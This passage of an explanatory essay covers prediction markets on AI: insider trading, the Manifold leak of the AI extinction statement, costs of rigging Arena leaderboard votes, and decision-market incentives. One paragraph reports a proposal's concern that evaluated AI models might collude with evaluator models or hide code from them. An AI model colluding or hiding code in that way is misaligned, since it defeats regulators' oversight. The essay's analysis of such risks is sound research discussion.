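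The proposal would probably not affect most AI markets. The CFTC can use this power only on contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that it adds by rule. A contract on a model's release date involves none of these, even if many employees know the date. A contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack would be covered, and the CFTC says it would be highly likely to find such a contract against the public interest.

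The CFTC took comments on its proposed rule until July 27, 2026, which is the latest confirmed step. Its 2011 rule remains in force unless the agency adopts a final version of the proposal. The 2011 rule bans contracts on the listed activities outright, but in practice the agency has decided case by case.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Hanson wants insiders to trade, and argues in *Why Prediction Markets Need Insider Trading* (2026) that the only good reason to trade is having information. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* takes a similar view. For AI, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising important markets to draw out what lab staff know about capabilities and risks.

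The case for letting insiders trade is strongest when a lab hides a danger. Suppose an engineer knows that a model has failed an internal safety test and that outside testers will probably find the same fault. She may be unwilling to speak publicly, but she could buy contracts on "the model will fail its outside evaluation". Her purchases would raise the price, say from 20 to 70 cents, and a regulator could ask the lab why. He would then have learned something that outside research might never have revealed. But he could not tell from the price what the fault was, and the engineer would still be breaking her duty to the lab.

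That breach of confidence is the most direct objection. A lab has good reasons to keep many secrets, and a subsidised market on a launch date offers its staff money to reveal them. Macey and Enriques would protect informed trading and exclude contracts that tempt traders to influence the outcome, but a contract safe from such influence can still reward a breach of confidence.

Another objection is that insiders drive away other traders. Dubach argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that wider spreads and departing traders cancel out the accuracy an insider adds. Trading figures show little sign of this so far. By Dubach's count, prediction markets handled $44 billion in 2025, about 300 times the level of early 2024. But most of Kalshi's volume is in sports, so the total could keep growing even if traders left small markets on company secrets. A sponsor can still keep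 such a market open by covering the market maker's losses, as with an LMSR.

Leaks can also be dangerous. If a contract on "someone will break this model's biology safeguards within a week" jumps to 95 cents, engineers learn that they should check the safeguards, but attackers learn where to look. And a lab that expects leaks may show its test results to fewer people, so fewer employees can object to a bad decision.

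Finally, trading gives insiders a reason to keep dangers secret. The engineer who buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents makes $8,000 if the model fails its evaluation. If she warns the public first and the price jumps to 90 cents, buying the same number of contracts makes her $1,000. She therefore gains by staying quiet until she has finished buying. After that, a public warning no longer reduces her profit, but it may reveal who she is.

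### The leak of the AI extinction statement

Traders on Manifold, a prediction platform that uses play money, did much of this in 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. On May 20, ten days before publication, a user called Quinesweeper opened markets on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

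Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes what followed. The May market opened at 50%, as all Manifold markets did, and traders with no inside information pushed it down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere, who suspected that a statement was coming but did not know the date, bought yes from the first day. Quinesweeper, who had inside information, began buying on May 21. Two days later, Hyperion, who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, told two others about it, and all three bought heavily.

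CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, fearing that an early leak would spoil its press plans. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. He then hid comments and changed his username, which only attracted more attention.

Firstuserhere had truthfully said that he had no inside information. He then recognised former colleagues among the buyers, and they confirmed the date when he asked. He stopped commenting but kept buying, while others still believed his denial. Screening his trades alone could not have shown when he went from skilled outsider to insider.

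The insiders also worked to keep the price too low. Some flooded the comments with jokes, which persuaded other users that there was no statement. A few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply from people betting no. Even under an LMSR, buying in small lots saves money if other traders push the price back down between purchases, as they did here.

Even Jack, Manifold's top forecaster at the time, lost money on the May market. He was 95% sure someone had inside information, but the markets for June and July led him to think the date was uncertain. He put the chance of a May release at 55% and bet no.

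Early on May 30, the price was 59%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement and heard a rumour of the release time, was refreshing the CAIS website. When the statement appeared, she bet the price up to 92%, at 10:06. CAIS announced it on Twitter at 10:30. Nechepurenko's score for this market depends heavily on which opening price and which moment of publication one chooses:

| Opening price used | News is the web page (price 59%) | News is the tweet (price 92%) |
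|---|---|---|
| 50%, Manifold's default | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 10%, after the first traders | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Hanson's side can fairly claim that insiders improved the market. Without them, the price would probably have stayed near 10%, and some outsiders worked out one to two weeks in advance that a statement was coming. But insiders who knew the event was almost certain left the price at 59%, because pushing it higher would have reduced their profit. The public got only vague advance notice of a statement it would soon read anyway.

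The statement came out as planned, so the harm CAIS feared did not happen. But Google had accidentally indexed the page, and a curious trader could have found it. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the market improved forecasts of whether a letter was coming but could have damaged public understanding overall if it had forced a rushed release. Manifold apologised for the stress but expected to keep refusing to delete markets. If the market had used real money, the insiders would have had a stronger reason to trade and probably also to hide.

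### Getting insider forecasts without trading

A regulator that wants to know what is happening inside a lab could demand access instead of paying employees to leak. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes this in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. Each model would separately estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. A high estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development, which would last until the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a set period.

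Each question would need to be worded as precisely as an event contract. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

This would avoid most of the problems with insider trading. The agency would have legal access, so nobody would need to breach a duty. No employee would profit from a hidden danger at an outsider's expense. To protect trade secrets, the models would run on secure computers with no outside connection and release only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations.

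The accuracy of the forecasts is less certain. According to Abaluck's June 2026 analysis, the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. He therefore proposes first testing whether models with inside access beat public forecasts of launch dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and using superforecasters alongside the models until the models catch up.

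A model that can read the launch schedule should easily beat the public at predicting launch dates, but that is weak evidence that it can judge the risk of a million deaths. Telling a true annual risk of 1% from one of 2% would take about 400 comparable one-year forecasts, by the same rough test used for bettors' skill. The tripwire makes checking even harder, because if a high forecast leads to a pause, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened.

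Labs would also have a reason to hide information, so Abaluck proposes audits and penalties, up to criminal charges, for those that do so deliberately. He also worries that the models under evaluation might collude with the evaluators or hide code from them. He suggests using evaluators from different developers, keeping their identity from the labs and raising an alarm at any sign of communication. These measures make collusion harder, but he accepts that they can't entirely stop a capable model from hiding code.

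The agency's staff would become new insiders, because they could bet on the forecasts before anyone else saw them. A public dashboard could also leak launch schedules. If the estimated chance of a launch within a month jumped from 10% to 95%, traders would learn as much as they would from an employee's tip. The agency could seal the launch forecasts until after each launch and still use them to check accuracy.

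The evaluators would read only what people had written down, and an engineer might never write down private doubts. To capture those doubts, Abaluck suggests that labs could also run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade. The lab would then be paying its own staff for their opinions, without employees breaching confidentiality or outsiders losing money. But the regulator would need to see the internal market's prices too, because a lab that kept them to itself could ignore an alarming one.

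## Bets whose holders can change the result or the price

Some bettors can change the result they are betting on. The clearest examples in AI are contracts on which company has the best model, because they settle according to Arena, where anyone can vote. By contrast, an employee who bets on a launch date takes money from other traders but usually doesn't change the date.

### Contracts on the Arena leaderboard

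An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the names and uses the votes to score every model. The gap *g* between two scores determines how often users should prefer the higher-scoring model:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

The top two models scored 1,539 and 1,528 on November 24, 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). An 11-point gap means users prefer the leader to the runner-up only 51.6% of the time, but a contract on the leader pays in full however small the gap.

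Kalshi's contracts name a model and Polymarket's name a company, so the two can settle differently. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models Kalshi had listed came first. For December, Kalshi reads Arena's leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the 31st and Polymarket reads it at noon, both without Arena's adjustment for the style of answers. Polymarket goes by rank and breaks ties by score, then by the alphabetical order of the companies. If Arena is offline, Polymarket waits. If Arena disappears for good, Polymarket's December contract settles as "Other", but the rules of the separate year-end contract, copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, call for another source.

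Polymarket's monthly volume on this question peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's volume that October was under $100,000. These totals count a contract every time it changes hands, so they overstate what a manipulator could win.

### How many votes it would take

Three groups of researchers used past votes to estimate how easily dishonest voters could change Arena's ranking. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) used 55,000 votes on 64 models. Making 10% of the votes random moved two of the three test models five places, and making 10% favour a chosen model raised it at least four. But Arena had already collected two million votes by then, so 10% would be 200,000 votes.

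Changing the leader may take far fewer votes. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, ran simulations on 1.7 million past votes. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Because Arena picks the models at random, an attacker would need about 45,000 prompts to cast those 696 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient strategy that could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes, though the models they promoted started well below the top.

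Huang and colleagues also worked out what such an attack would cost:

cost = accounts × cost per account + prompts × cost per prompt + preparation

Without defences, the estimated total cost of an attack is about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Logins raise the cost of each account, voting limits force an attacker to use more accounts, and CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each prompt. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts.

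Spotting dishonest voters by how they vote is harder. Min and colleagues tested a rule that suspends accounts for repetitive voting, and it removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. When they discarded votes that contradicted past results, their best strategies still gained about six places. An unusual vote is also weak evidence of cheating, because honest people disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four conscientious students to judge answers to open-ended questions and found little agreement.

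Arena already had bot detection and voting limits, and it worked with Huang's team on adding logins and more bot checks. In January 2025, it said it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. It has since published its ranking code and, from July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. The studies therefore don't show what an attack would cost today, as the bot-detection company Castle acknowledges in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*.

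### Labs that enter many models

A lab can improve its leaderboard ranking without dishonest votes by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some labs could do this on Arena, and that Meta had privately tested 27 models there before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

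Suppose a lab enters 27 identical models and each receives 1,000 votes. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. On average, the top-scoring model would land about 22 points above its true level, which is twice the gap between the top two models in November.

Arena replied that this bias "vanishes rapidly". The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets labs test several versions, but a score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove a real advantage with Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry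 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena also sends labs their private results. A lab's staff can therefore know where an unreleased model would rank, and the lab decides when to release it.

### How large a position is safe

Suppose that spending *C* dollars raises the chance of a result by *d*. Someone who holds *X* one-dollar contracts on that result gains about *Xd* − *C* by spending the money, so manipulation doesn't pay as long as:

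*X* < *C* / *d*

If an attack costs $20,000 and raises the chance of a win by 40 percentage points, the limit is 50,000 contracts. The price the holder paid doesn't matter, because he has already spent that money when he decides whether to cheat. If he plans to cheat before he buys, his purchases push up the price and reduce his profit, so the limit is stricter than necessary.

The organiser has to use the *C* and *d* of whoever can change the result most cheaply. A manager may be able to bring a launch forward by two days at almost no cost. Even a small position would then tempt him to do so, so the organiser has to exclude him altogether.

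A safe limit may also be too low to pay for research. The outsider with the $20,000 tests needs about 67,000 contracts to recover his costs. With a limit of 50,000, he expects to get back only $15,000, so he doesn't run the tests.

The limit fails if one person can hold several accounts. With three accounts, the attacker can hold 150,000 contracts and gain $60,000 from an attack that still costs $20,000. If friends will lend him accounts for $200 each, the organiser would have to cap each account at 500 contracts to make borrowing another account unprofitable. She could instead cap the total number of contracts on the question at 50,000, so that someone who held all of them would only break even. But the winners could then collect no more than $50,000 in total.

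She can allow larger positions by changing what the contract pays. If a contract pays a dollar for first place, a tiny change in score can decide whether it pays. If it instead paid 1 cent for each point by which a model's score exceeded 1,500, up to 100 points, an attack that raised the score by two points would gain only 2 cents per contract. If that attack cost $20,000, the safe limit would rise to a million contracts.

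### Who pays when someone moves the settlement price

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines contracts that pay $1 if the price of an asset such as Bitcoin finishes above a certain level. In its model, a manipulator or an ordinary trader first buys the contract. Then either an informed trader or a noise trader places an order for the asset itself. One last order for the asset arrives just before settlement, and if a manipulator holds the contract, she places that order. She knows nothing about the asset's value, but she can buy the asset to push up its price.

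The asset's market maker can see that someone has bought the contract, but not whether the buyer is a manipulator. She therefore treats a late purchase of the asset as a possible attempt to push up its price, and raises the price less than she otherwise would. This hurts ordinary buyers of the contract, because good news about the asset now raises the asset's price less before settlement.

Suppose the asset is worth either $1 above or $1 below the level in the contract, 40% of ordinary orders for it are informed, and settlement adds a random error of up to 10 cents. The manipulator then does best by being the buyer about 13 times in 1,000. The other 987 buyers pay 50 cents for a contract that returns 48.7 cents on average, so they lose about $12.60 in total. The manipulator keeps about 33 cents of this after losing about $2.50 on the asset, and the contract's market maker gets about $9.75.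 Competition doesn't force her to charge buyers less, because sellers have the same problem in reverse and she can't sell for less than she pays.

The researchers then looked for manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, launched in February 2026. After the launch, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each settlement, and prices partly reversed soon afterwards. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large late order ran against it.

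The researchers classed 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators. Together, these wallets made $8.2 million in the affected contracts over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. The researchers identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of the wallets' owners may just have been lucky.

A rule change in August gives better evidence. Polymarket began settling on an average price, and the averaging period soon became the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual late orders largely disappeared. Wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Luck would explain some of the fall in their earnings, but not the change in the orders.

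Averaging would help less on Arena, because a dishonest vote keeps affecting the score until Arena removes it. Delaying settlement would help more. In June 2026, a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart, and Kalshi settled a contract on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. By Castle's account, the winners may have made about 20 times their stake, although nobody has shown that a bettor was behind the streams. A contract that settled on the corrected figures a week later would have paid the other side.

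### When bettors judge the result

Even an honest source needs someone to interpret it. In the system Polymarket used in early 2025, anyone could propose a result by putting up a deposit. If others kept disputing it, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA voted on the answer. Those who voted with the majority earned a reward and the rest paid a penalty, which encouraged holders to vote as they expected others to.

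Token holders who voted on how a Polymarket contract settled could also bet on it. In March 2025, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as yes, although the two countries had signed nothing. Bettors accused a large token holder of swinging the vote, and Polymarket refused to refund them. DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* reports other complaints that traders had manipulated results, which the accused traders deny.

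The position limit applies to voters as well. Suppose a token holder's votes raise the chance of a false result by 20 percentage points, and he pays a $1,000 penalty if he ends up in the minority. He can profit from voting dishonestly once he holds more than 5,000 contracts. The sponsor of an evaluation market can avoid this by naming a paid referee who may not bet. Traders then have to trust the referee, but they know who is responsible for the result.

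### Bets that pay for an accident

Some contracts could reward a person for causing harm. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company suffers a serious security breach this year, and it trades at 2 cents. An employee who could buy 50,000 contracts would pay $1,000 and collect $50,000 if he let an attacker in. The risk of prison would deter most people, but the limit on how many contracts one person can hold has to be low enough to deter the person least afraid of being caught.

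Smaller incidents are easier to produce. If a contract settles on the number of AI accidents in a public database that accepts reports from anyone, a bettor can send in more reports. US law requires exchanges to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, but a sponsor who runs her own market has to check for this herself.

Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied payments that never reward harm in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). If a forecaster stands to win $500 from an accident, a sponsor could promise him a bonus of at least $500 if none happens, which would remove his financial reason to cause one. But the sponsor must offer such a bonus to everyone who could cause an accident, so the cost grows with the number of forecasters, unlike in an LMSR market.

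A simpler solution is to ask a question whose answer people can only change in useful ways. A contract on "a tester will get past this model's safeguards before release" gives its holders a reason to look for a way past them. If the rules count only flaws reported privately to the lab, a trader who makes the event happen helps the sponsor.

### A company that wants its risk to look low

A company can also manipulate the price without changing the event. Suppose the true chance that a company's model will cause a serious accident this year is 10%, and the company wants the market to show 3%. In an LMSR market with *b* set to $1,000, it can push the price from 10 to 3 cents by spending $1,204 on "no" shares. Its expected loss is only $53. Another trader can expect to make the same amount by correcting the price, which is too little to justify paying for research.

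Distorting the price costs much more in a deeper market. With *b* at $104,000, the same push has an expected loss of about $5,500, and anyone who corrects it can expect to gain as much. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, where the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, the company would need 70% of the money in the market to bring the price down to 3 cents.

Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2009, using a model similar to Kyle's, that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the informed trader made $50 on average when noise traders' net order was typically 1,000 contracts. If a manipulator whose aims are unknown adds an order of typically 3,000 contracts, the informed trader makes about $158 on average. Research that costs $100, which would have lost money before, is now worth doing, and the price reflects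 half of the information it produces.

Laboratory results on price manipulation are mixed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* describes a 2006 experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to push the price in one direction. The other traders expected this and adjusted the prices they would accept, so accuracy did not suffer. But Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013) that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading people could make prices uninformative and fool observers who relied on those prices.

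Small online markets also recover slowly from manipulation. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random trades in 817 Manifold markets. The effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still visible. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside estimate of the probability were harder to manipulate.

An AI company controls much of the information, an advantage that the manipulators in these experiments lacked. It can forbid its staff to bet and deny outsiders the access needed to test the model. Hanson and Oprea's argument holds only if someone can find out the truth and afford to trade on it. If only the company's staff know the risk, a large subsidy won't correct the price unless they are allowed to trade or the company has to let outside testers in.

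### When the price changes the decision

A company has more reason to manipulate a price that regulators act on, and such a price can mislead them even if everyone is honest. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model causes a serious accident, and a regulator will block the model if the contract trades above 20 cents. Traders know that the chance of an accident is 50% if the company releases the model and 2% if the regulator blocks it. At 15 cents, they expect the model to be released, so the contract is worth 50 cents and they buy. At 25 cents, they expect it to be blocked, so the contract is worth 2 cents and they sell. The price stays around 20 cents, and the regulator never learns that releasing the model carries a 50% chance of an accident.

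Hanson's usual remedy is a conditional contract. Traders bet on whether there will be an accident if the model is released, and the market cancels and refunds the bets if it isn't. The price can then rise to 50 cents and still be accurate, even if that prevents the release. But cancelling bets allows another kind of manipulation, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010).

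Suppose a lab will choose whichever of two release plans has the lower predicted chance of an accident, and each plan has its own LMSR market with *b* at $1,000. One trader knows the true chances:

| | Market price | True chance | Expected profit from correcting the price, if the lab chooses the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12% | 10% | $2 |
| Plan B | 50% | 20% | $193 |

If she corrects both prices, the lab chooses plan A and she makes $2. If she instead raises plan A's price to 21% and lowers plan B's to 20%, she makes $193 and the lab chooses plan B, which she knows has twice plan A's risk of an accident. Her false bet on plan A costs her nothing, because the market cancels it.

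*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows how to remove this incentive. The lab must give every plan some chance of being chosen, and divide the winnings and losses on the chosen plan by the chance it had. If the lab follows the market 95% of the time and takes the other plan 5% of the time, it multiplies winnings and losses on the other plan by 20 when it takes that plan. The trader then expects about $195 if she is honest about both plans and $152 if she lies about plan A.

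To keep forecasters honest this way, the lab must sometimes choose the plan it thinks is worse. It also risks losing more money. In a market that opens at 50 cents, its maximum loss is $693 under the ordinary rule, but nearly $14,000 if the plan with a 5% chance of being chosen comes up. And a regulator would not accept a one-in-20 chance of releasing a model it considered dangerous just to keep forecasters honest. The method is better suited to choices where a mistake does little harm, such as which of two safety tests to run first.

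## AI-risk questions that no one can settle or collect on

A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity is worthless to its buyer, because he won't be alive to collect. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% has no more reason to pay 5 cents for it than someone who puts it at 1%. Both would rather sell, since the seller keeps the 5 cents if humanity survives, so the contract trades near zero whatever people believe. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, had seen people bet against AI extinction for "free internet points" and asked why anyone would put real money on "a position they literally cannot win". A few people might buy to make a point or to resell at a higher price, but then the price reflects what they expect the next buyer to pay.

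Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. Money may lose most of its value, and the exchange may fail. Suppose a trader gives a disaster probability *q*, expects a dollar afterwards to be worth a fraction *m* of what it would otherwise be worth, and thinks the exchange will still pay with probability *s*. Her expected gain in the disaster has to cover her expected loss if there is none, so the most she will pay is:

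price = *q s m* / (*q m* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens. A trader thinks the disaster has a 10% chance, and that if it happens, a dollar will buy a fifth as much and the exchange will have an even chance of surviving. She would pay at most 1.1 cents for the contract, so anyone who read that price as her probability would put it about nine times too low. Prices can also overstate probabilities. An office worker who would value a dollar twice as much after losing his job might pay 18 cents for a similar contract on mass layoffs that he thinks have a 10% chance.

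### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can still work if the pessimist gets her money while she can spend it. A sceptic pays her $100 now, and she repays *k* times as much after *T* years if the world survives. If he puts the chance of extinction at *p* and could earn interest *r* elsewhere, he breaks even when:

*k* = (1 + *r*)^*T* / (1 − *p*)

If the sceptic puts the risk at 10%, then with 5% interest over ten years *k* is 1.81, and the pessimist would owe him $181 for every $100 he gives her now. Of that, $163 is what he could have had from a bank, and $18 compensates him for the risk that nobody will be left to repay him. If she puts the risk at 40%, she would agree to owe as much as $271, so any figure between $181 and $271 looks good to both. If they settle on $220, an observer can infer that her estimate is above 26% and his is below it.

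The pessimist gains only if she spends the money. If she leaves the $100 in an account at 5%, she has $163 when the $181 falls due, and if the world ends first, she has gained nothing. But if she spends it, she may be unable to repay the sceptic, especially if she made no plans for a future she didn't expect. She could put $181 in escrow to reassure the sceptic, but then she would have less to spend than before the bet.

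Default risk is also hard to tell from extinction risk. If the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that she won't pay even if the world survives, he needs $226 instead of $181. An observer who assumed she was sure to pay would infer a 28% chance of extinction from the $226.

The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The probability of AI ending the world at which Caplan would break even depends heavily on what he could have earned above inflation. It is 35% at a return of 2% a year, 17% at 4%, and 6% at 5%. For $100, each man's public reputation is probably enough security. An exchange that offered the same bet to strangers for $10,000 would need to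 assess whether they could repay a decade later, and the odds would differ for each borrower.

### Money tied up for years

Lost interest also distorts the prices of ordinary contracts on distant events. As with the worthless 3-cent contract that few traders bother to sell, the cost falls mostly on the side that ties up more money. The economist Werner Antweiler analysed the effect on prices in 2012. Suppose everyone agrees that an event two years away has a 5% chance, and safe investments pay 4% a year. Traders who care only about expected profit won't buy above 4.6 cents or sell below 12.2 cents, so a price of 12 cents can stand uncorrected. Prices near $1 are too low for the same reason, so delay pushes prices towards 50 cents. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reports that Page and Clemen, studying 1,787 markets on the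 former exchange Intrade, found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in markets more than 100 days from settlement.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Too few long-running markets have settled since then to show the effect of paying interest, so Maresca simulated it. In each of 400 sessions, ten AI agents with $10,000 each traded a contract whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each agent privately saw 200 random draws from that probability, and could also invest in a safe asset or a risky one. Some sessions had a four-day horizon and others a two-year one.

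| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Interest removed about 83% of the error the longer horizon had added, though that error was already small, about a tenth of what Antweiler's theory predicted. Maresca suggests that real long-dated markets look worse partly because traders know less about distant events, whereas the agents in this experiment had equally good information at both horizons. They also got that information for free, so the experiment can't show whether interest would make expensive research on a distant AI risk worthwhile. Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current value, not its cost, so a trader whose $500 position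 falls to $250 earns half as much interest while she waits to be proved right.

Interest paid by the exchange would help only the extinction contract's sellers. Without it, someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere wouldn't sell a ten-year contract below 39 cents, so a stray price of 20 cents might last for years. If the exchange also paid 5%, he would sell at almost any price, and the contract would fall to zero faster.

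### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another way around both problems is to pay forecasters now, by comparing their forecasts with other people's. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize shrinks with the square of the distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best guide to what that team will forecast.

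Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They might all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers showed that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious modelling, and everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same number.

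In a test on questions with known answers, the method did almost as well as ordinary scoring. The researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. They offered one group prizes for being close to the truth and another for being close to a panel of superforecasters. The two groups' central forecasts had indistinguishable typical errors, and both groups beat a third whose prizes were random. When the researchers also counted forecasts of unlikely high and low values, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against the truth.

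A second study asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how many American lives 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but agreement is weaker evidence when both teams read the same sources. Their combined median forecast for US Covid deaths in 2020, made that August, was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

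The method works worst for participants who hold secret information. Suppose an engineer knows of a failed safety test and puts the chance of a serious accident at 40%, but expects the other team's median to be 10%. She maximises her prize by reporting 10%. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure foreign-language article, but not when it is a test result that a lab keeps secret.

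Two friends on opposite teams can also agree on their answers and skip the research. Keeping team membership secret and scoring each person against several teams both make this harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) still recommends the method for extinction questions, where the outcome would come too late for forecasters to learn from it.

### Markets that settle on the last forecast

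Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters see and build on each other's reports. Traders arrive one at a time, and each reports a probability. After every report the market closes with a small fixed chance, and the last trader's forecast then stands in for the outcome. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, a trader who reports *q* receives:

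*b* [*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))]

where *r* is the last trader's forecast. This is the LMSR payment with *r* in place of a yes or no. If *b* is $1,000, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% makes $123 if the last trader says 75%, and loses $223 if the last trader says 50%.

A trader might exaggerate to influence the person who will score her, because two confident forecasts that agree pay better than two cautious ones. The researchers therefore give the last *k* traders a flat fee and score only the earlier ones, so that at least *k* new pieces of information separate each scored trader from the last forecast. If each later trader has a test that is right 80% of the time, their formula limits the gap between a trader's belief and the last forecast she expects to about 10 percentage points with ten such tests, and to 1 point with twenty. A market designed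 for 40 scored traders and ten unscored ones would have a 2% chance of closing after each report, so no trader could know she was last.

Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but under demanding conditions. Traders must be rational, indifferent to risk and interested only in their pay. They must start from the same beliefs and agree on how to interpret evidence. Their information must also consist of independent readings of the truth, like two tests of the same model, rather than different parts of the answer. Twenty people are unlikely to have independent private evidence of this kind about human extinction.

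The condition that traders start from the same beliefs is the least realistic one for AI risk. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) consider a market with two camps that start from different beliefs. If the last trader came from one camp and ignored the other, everyone in the other camp would lose money for reporting honestly. They suspect that the market might then work much like a vote. They also note that if traders are anonymous, one person can make several of the final trades, so those trades no longer add independent information. A group that makes half of all the trades has an even chance of making the last one.

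An insider at least has a chance of persuading the traders who follow her. If the engineer raises the forecast from 10% to 40% and the last trader also says 40%, she makes $311. If later traders don't believe her and return the forecast to 10%, she loses $226, even if she was right. An ordinary market would eventually pay her for being right about an event that other people can observe.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that a market settled on its own final price would work, and compares it to a bubble, because nothing outside the market fixes the contract's value. The survey describes one market on scientific replications that organisers settled this way when the replications took too long. The traders had expected ordinary settlement, so their accuracy doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had expected the final price to decide their payouts.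 Srinivasan and colleagues' version has the random ending and flat fees that the replication market lacked, but they had not yet tested it on real forecasters.

### Paying for evidence as well as opinions

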